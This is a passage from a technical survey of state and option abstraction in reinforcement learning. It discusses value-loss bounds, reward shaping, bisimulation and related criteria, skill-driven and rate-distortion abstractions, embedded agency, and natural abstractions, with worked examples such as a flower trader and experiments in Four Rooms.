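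With high probability, the number of episodes in which RARL is not near-optimal is at most polynomial in the relevant quantities, and it grows only linearly with the number of episodes that each option learner needs. The proof assumes that the abstraction is admissible, that suitable options exist for its transitions, and that options learned early remain adequate when later ones change where the agent enters a group. RARL takes φ as given and cannot correct it. The paper reports no experiments and covers only one layer of abstraction. Its abstract process depends on two successive groups, so adding a second layer would first require turning pairs of groups into states.

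### Using the levels as guidance

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, uses several levels of abstraction without restricting what the agent can express. The levels form a chain of MDPs, each a coarser model of the one below. The agent solves the coarsest first. At the next level down, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the optimal value of the abstract state corresponding to s. The agent therefore gets immediate feedback for moving towards promising regions, even before it first reaches the goal.

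With episodes of limited length, such extra rewards can change which policy is best. The method therefore trains two learners on the same experience. One learns from the extra rewards and chooses the actions, while the other learns only from the original rewards. If the learning algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, the second learner converges to the true optimum however poor the abstraction is. A bad abstraction only slows learning, so losses cannot build up from level to level as they do in Theorem 3. However, the agent still has to search the full space of policies.

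The quality of the guidance depends on the abstraction. In goal-based problems, the policy that is best under the extra rewards loses at most $2|\bar S|(\varepsilon + \gamma\nu)/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value. Here ε measures how far that policy's probabilities of moving to each group after each number of steps differ from those of an optimal policy, and ν measures how much values vary among the states through which the agent can pass from one group to another. The proof bounds the loss from a single option, then adds up the losses using the value bound of Abel and colleagues.

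In a grid of eight rooms, ordinary Q-learning failed to converge within 300,000 steps, but it converged reliably with the extra rewards. Learning slowed when the abstract model contained one or two passages that did not exist in the grid, but the agent still found the desired policy. Cipollone and colleagues also tested three levels: a simulated robot moving continuously, a grid, and a map of regions. The robot had to visit two rooms in sequence and interact with anyone inside. The extra rewards from the grid again helped, although the published curve shows the learner that received them, and the convergence guarantee applies only to the learner that did not.

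### What good options can express

Abel and colleagues' experiments all use a single level, so they do not test κ, ℓ or Theorem 3. The researchers built the options by computing an optimal policy, making a slightly worse version of it, and cutting that version into one option per group. The results therefore show what an agent can express and learn once it has good options, but not how it could discover them.

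One test compares the optimal value with the best value that the options can express, both measured from the start state:

| Problem | Optimal value | Best expressible value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1% |
| Lava Maze | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1% |
| Random MDP | 76.12 | 72.12 | 5% |
| Hanoi | 0.74 | 0.66 | 11% |
| Taxi | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0% |

The shortfall is small in most of these problems but clearly larger in Hanoi. The table may understate the value loss because it covers only the start state. The results also do not show that the theoretical bound is tight. With an option error of 0.05, which the learning tests below used, the bound allows a loss of 1 at γ = 0.95 and more at any higher γ. No policy in Four Rooms is worth more than 1, so a bound that large does not rule out any policy there.

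### What an agent learns with them

The main learning test used Double Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps two estimates of each action's value to avoid overestimating it. The agent started in the lower left corner of Four Rooms, the goal was in the upper right, and there was no slipping. Abel and colleagues gave the agent between one and five options per room and 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 samples of experience, and averaged the results over 25 runs. One option in each room was nearly optimal, and any others moved the agent at random until it left the room.

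With one good option per room, the agent behaved nearly optimally after only 100 samples. An agent with one option per room has no choices to make, however, so this result provides little evidence about learning. With more options and the same number of samples, the agent learned worse policies, which approached the optimum as the samples increased. When all the options were random, it failed even with 1,000,000 samples. Abel's dissertation reports the same pattern for three other learning algorithms, which needed very different amounts of experience.

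The design separates the number of choices from the range of behaviour better than the experiments of Jong and colleagues did. All the added options follow the same random policy, so five options per room allow 625 assignments but only 16 different behaviours, the same 16 as with two options. The slowdown beyond two options therefore comes from the extra copies. Extra good options might not slow learning as much, because the copies also raised the share of bad options from a half to four fifths.

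Abel and colleagues also compared their agent with agents that used only primitive actions and agents that had *eigenoptions*, options designed to help exploration. In Four Rooms, over 500 episodes of 75 steps, the agent with near-optimal options did well after only a few episodes. The agents with only primitive actions still had no reasonable policy after about 400. The agents with eigenoptions failed, with or without primitive actions. The comparison greatly favours the near-optimal options because they already contain most of the solution to the task.

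Part of the speed also comes from grouping cells into rooms. When the agent learned something about one cell, it updated the value of the whole room, while ordinary Q-learning learned values only along a narrow part of the grid.

In a fairer test, Abel and colleagues varied the goal. They gave each goal its own abstract state, drew goals at random, and restarted learning for each of 50 draws. For goals they had used to build the options, the agent usually found a high-value policy in under 50 episodes. Its advantage over an agent with only primitive actions shrank when the draws included new goals close to the old ones. It did worse overall than that agent when the draws included distant goals, chosen so that the options could not represent good routes to them.

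In these tests, learning with both eigenoptions and primitive actions usually matched ordinary learning and sometimes beat it, but learning with eigenoptions alone never produced a good policy.

A good policy can still be hard to find even when the abstraction can express it. Abel and colleagues note that a learning agent must also represent policies of intermediate quality on its way to a good one. Two abstractions with the same value loss can therefore require very different amounts of experience. Abel and colleagues leave open which abstractions make near-optimal policies easy to learn.

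## Other criteria for a good abstraction, and theories of agents

Value loss depends only on the best policy that an abstraction can express. An agent may also need to find that policy by planning with a simplified model, reuse the abstraction when its goal changes, or check that a plan is safe. Researchers have proposed criteria for each of these needs, and an abstraction that preserves more information usually merges fewer states.

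### Keeping every one-step consequence

The strictest common criterion is *bisimulation*, which groups two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. An exact MDP homomorphism applies the same test after matching up actions between the two states.

Bisimulation preserves the value of every policy over the groups, for any discount factor. The groups also remain valid for any new reward function that gives the same rewards to members of the same group. However, few states can be grouped this way. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) compared groupings on three small test problems, and bisimulation merged no states in any of them. Homomorphisms reduced the number of state-action pairs by 5% in Four Rooms, 67% in Taxi and 80% in DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key to open a door.

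Abel's dissertation lists five kinds of state abstraction, following a classification by Li, Walsh and Littman. Each row below permits every grouping that the rows above it permit, and more.

| States in a group must have the same | Is the best policy of the abstract model always optimal in the original problem? |
|---|---|
| rewards and probabilities of reaching each group, for every action | Yes |
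| value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| best action, with the same value | Yes |
| best action | No |

A small example shows what goes wrong in the last row. A trader has flowers that are either fresh or wilted. Selling them ends the episode and earns 10 if they are fresh and 1 if they are wilted. Displaying fresh flowers for one step earns 2, but then they wilt. Displaying wilted flowers earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, selling immediately is best in both states. For fresh flowers, selling immediately is worth 10 and displaying them first is worth 2.9. For wilted flowers, the values are 1 and 0.9.

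If we merge the two states, the value loss is zero, because the trader can still follow the policy "always sell". Bisimulation forbids the merger because the rewards differ, and here the stricter rule prevents a planning error. If the abstract model gives the two states equal weight, selling earns 5.5. Displaying earns 1 and leaves the trader in the same abstract state, so displaying forever seems to be worth 10. A planner that uses this model will never sell. It will actually earn 2 if the flowers start fresh and nothing if they start wilted.

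φ-relative options would avoid this particular mistake. The model of an option covers its whole run, so "keep displaying" would have an average worth of 1. But the problem returns one step earlier. Suppose the trader first has to bring the flowers to the shop, either quickly, so that they arrive fresh, or slowly, which earns 3 on the way but lets them wilt. The quick route is really worth 9 and the slow one 3.9. In the averaged model both routes lead to the same abstract state, worth 5.5, so the slow route looks better, by 7.95 to 4.95.

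This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the dissertation, which gives best-action grouping a value loss of zero but reports that it can fail to preserve the optimal policy. An agent can always express an optimal policy with such a grouping, but it may not find that policy by planning in the abstract model.

One-step consequences matter for more than planning. For example, two states might each be worth 1. In one, the agent receives 1 for certain. In the other, it has an equal chance of receiving 2 or falling into lava and receiving nothing. An abstraction based on value alone can merge these states, but anyone who wants to keep a robot out of the lava needs to distinguish them.

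*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) presents a general theory of which properties survive abstraction. It covers properties that obey a one-step rule. For example, under a fixed policy, a state is safe only if nothing is wrong now and the next state is almost surely safe too. Value obeys a similar rule. Zhang and colleagues proved that if a mapping preserves one-step behaviour exactly, these properties carry over to the abstract problem.

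In Zhang and colleagues' construction, an abstract state counts as safe if at least one of its members is safe. This is sound when all the members behave alike. If we grouped states by value instead, the state beside the lava would count as safe because it would share a group with the state that has the certain reward. The theorems require exact preservation, and Zhang and colleagues leave approximate versions and learning algorithms to future work.

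### Starting from the skills

Abel and colleagues choose the groups first and then look for options that fit them. A robot often comes with its skills already built, and then it makes more sense to ask what the robot has to know in order to use them. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, answer with two conditions. For every skill o and every state s that the agent can reach,

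$$T(s' \mid s, o) = T(s' \mid \phi(s), o) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(o \text{ can start} \mid s) = \Pr(o \text{ can start} \mid \phi(s)),$$

where T gives the probabilities of the states in which the skill ends. The abstract state must therefore contain enough information to predict what each skill will do and whether it is available. They proved that simulating sequences of skills in the abstract model gives the right distribution of outcomes if and only if φ meets the condition on T and availability.

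This criterion is stricter than bisimulation in one respect, because φ(s) must predict the next ground state and not just its group. But it must do so only for the given skills, and the criterion doesn't constrain the reward, so the same model can serve many goals.

The abstract state sometimes has to be continuous. If a skill moves the agent one metre north, the end point depends on the starting point, so the agent needs to remember where it started. It doesn't need to for a skill like "go to the doorway", which always ends in the same place.

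Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris trained neural networks to find such a φ by maximising the information that the abstract state and the skill carry about the outcome. In one test, Pinball, the agent sees an image of a ball in a maze and has skills that move the ball a fixed distance. The learned state kept the ball's position and dropped its velocity. In the other test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had eight skills for walking in different directions. Out of 29 numbers describing the ant's body and location, the learned state mainly kept its position and torso orientation, and dropped most of the information about its joints.

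The agents then practised reaching several goals in the learned models. In Pinball, the agent did about as well as one that learned directly in the game. In the ant maze, it learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, two general-purpose methods that learn a model by reconstructing what the agent observes. These results show that the skills are a good guide to what a state should contain, though we learn little from them about where good skills come from.

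Dropping information limits the possible goals. A model without velocity is no help if the task is to hit a target at high speed. There is also a limit on what "value-preserving" means here. If the predicted outcome distributions are off by at most $e_T$ in total and the rewards by at most $e_R$, then for any policy over the abstract states, the predicted and true values differ by at most

$$\frac{e_R + \gamma\,\text{VMax}\,e_T}{1-\gamma},$$

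where VMax is the highest possible value. This limits how badly the model can mislead a planner, but not how far the skills themselves fall short of $V^*$.

*Skill-Driven Neurosymbolic State Abstractions* (2025), by Ahmetoglu, James and colleagues, also starts from the skills but defines an abstract state as a probability distribution over ground states. The distribution gives the probability of each ground state the agent might be in after running a skill. In the flower example, the quick and slow routes would lead to different distributions and therefore different abstract states, so the planner would no longer treat them as the same. One ground state can belong to several abstract states, depending on how the agent got there.

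For the abstract problem to be an MDP, the abstract state must also determine which skills the agent can use next. If a skill sometimes ends where the agent can jump and sometimes where it can't, Ahmetoglu and colleagues split the outcome into two abstract states, each with its own probability. They applied the method to a maze that the agent sees as images. They also developed a version for skills that change only some of the variables describing the world, which keeps the variables separate, and applied it to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

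### Paying for detail only when it helps

The criteria so far specify what the abstraction must keep, and its size follows from that. Rosas instead trades size against accuracy, using rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory about how few bits can describe something if some error is acceptable.

The method assigns ground states and actions to abstract ones with certain probabilities, and chooses these probabilities to minimise

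$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\,\Delta.$$

The first term is the number of bits that the abstract state $\bar S$ keeps about the ground state S. The second, weighted by λ, is the number of further bits that the abstract action $\bar A$ keeps about the state and action. Δ is the average distortion, which measures how much rewards and next-state distributions change when an abstract pair replaces a ground pair. The abstraction is coarse when β is small and becomes more detailed as β grows.

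Rosas also proved a bound that suggests when to add detail. The error in the agent's estimate of $V^*$ is at most

$$\frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem, and the abstraction error is the largest error that the simplification introduces. With γ = 0.9 and both errors at 0.05, the bound is 1. Reducing the learning error to 0.005 lowers the bound only to 0.55, and further practice cannot lower it below 0.5. The agent should therefore start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

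In the three test problems, Rosas measured how much information the abstraction held when the agent first performed optimally. The effective number of state-action pairs was 32% of the original in Four Rooms, 16% in Taxi and 13% in DoorKey, compared with 95%, 33% and 20% for exact homomorphisms. Most of the reduction came from states in Four Rooms and from actions in Taxi. In a fourth problem, the agent had to keep a ring of up to seven computers running. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the original number of state-action pairs to perform near-optimally.

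These are considerable savings, but the method needs a measure of distortion, which depends on the task's rewards and transitions. The bound also covers the worst case, while the optimisation minimises an average, so the adaptive rule is guaranteed only under further conditions. Rosas leaves options to future work. An abstraction of Four Rooms with four groups and one option per group is far smaller than 32% of the original only if the count leaves out the options' policies, which still specify a move for every cell.

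### What makes an abstraction worth having

Abel's dissertation sets three requirements for a good abstraction: it should keep near-optimal behaviour, be cheap to construct, and make learning or planning easier. Any two of these are easy to satisfy. Leaving the problem as it is costs nothing and keeps all behaviour. Merging everything into one state with one action also costs nothing and makes decisions trivial. If cost doesn't matter, one can solve the problem first and then group states by their best action. (Abel claims that planning in the resulting model returns an optimal policy, which the flower example contradicts. Grouping by best action *and* value repairs the argument.)

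Value preservation covers only the requirement about behaviour. Building an abstraction with little computation may be the hardest of the three requirements to guarantee. As Abel reports, Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the most compressed state abstraction is NP-hard, and Jinnai and colleagues proved the same for finding options that make planning as fast as possible. No known method solves all large instances of such problems in a reasonable time, so an agent will usually have to settle for an abstraction that is good enough.

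Abel offers an argument for why agents with limited resources should use abstraction, but calls the discussion partly speculative. The argument assumes that the worlds we care about follow simple laws, even though they look complicated. An agent with a small model can do more useful computation in each time step, and a model that captures more of the underlying laws makes better predictions. Successful agents should therefore tend to have simple models that recover those laws. Abel adds that agents that don't build abstractions explicitly may still do so implicitly, and suggests testing for this by looking for compression in their internal computations.

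The case for small models is convincing, but the link to simple laws is weaker, because a law can be simple to state and still take a great deal of computation to apply. A few rules describe how gas molecules collide, yet no agent can follow every molecule in a room. An agent does better with temperature and pressure, which are useful summaries but not the underlying laws. Rooms and doorways similarly help an agent plan because they leave out most of what happens.

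### Agents inside the world they model

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes further limits on an agent. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in. It cannot hold a complete model of that world, because it is smaller than the world and the model would have to include the agent itself. They contrast this agent with a video game player, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controls.

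The 2020 theorems of Abel and colleagues apply to an agent that is separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. They assume a finite MDP, and both φ and the options' policies take its full state as input. An embedded agent can't observe or store the full state, which would include its own memory. It observes only part of the state, so two situations that look the same to it may require different actions.

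The theorems also measure loss against $V^*$, which depends on one fixed reward function. Changing the goal can make a good set of options useless, as the experiments with distant goals showed. An embedded agent may also learn that the concepts that define its goal don't match the world, and then it has to work out what the goal means in its new model.

Finally, an MDP separates the agent from the world. The action is an external input to the transition function, and nothing in the world interferes with the agent's policy as it runs. In reality, an accident can damage the hardware that runs an option, and other agents may predict the policy and react in advance. An engineer can reasonably ignore these problems for a robot in a small, well-understood setting, but an embedded agent could not use these theorems to check its own model of the whole world.

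John Wentworth's natural abstractions are a way to simplify a world that is too large to model, and they don't depend on a goal. They keep the information about a system that is relevant far away from it. In a gas, for example, the exact positions of the molecules soon stop mattering to anything at a distance, but the temperature and pressure still matter. Formally, if X is the detailed state of the system and Y is something distant, a good summary f(X) is one for which Y is independent of X given f(X). Wentworth hypothesizes that many different kinds of minds will arrive at roughly the same summaries, because the summaries depend on the structure of the world and not on what each mind wants.

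This criterion and value preservation can each require information that the other lets an abstraction discard. The trader can ignore whether the flowers are fresh, since selling is best either way. But their freshness determines whether the sale leaves 10 or 1 in the till, which affects the world elsewhere, so a natural abstraction would keep it. Conversely, the exact heights of the pins inside a lock make almost no difference across the street, but a locksmith cutting a key needs to know them.
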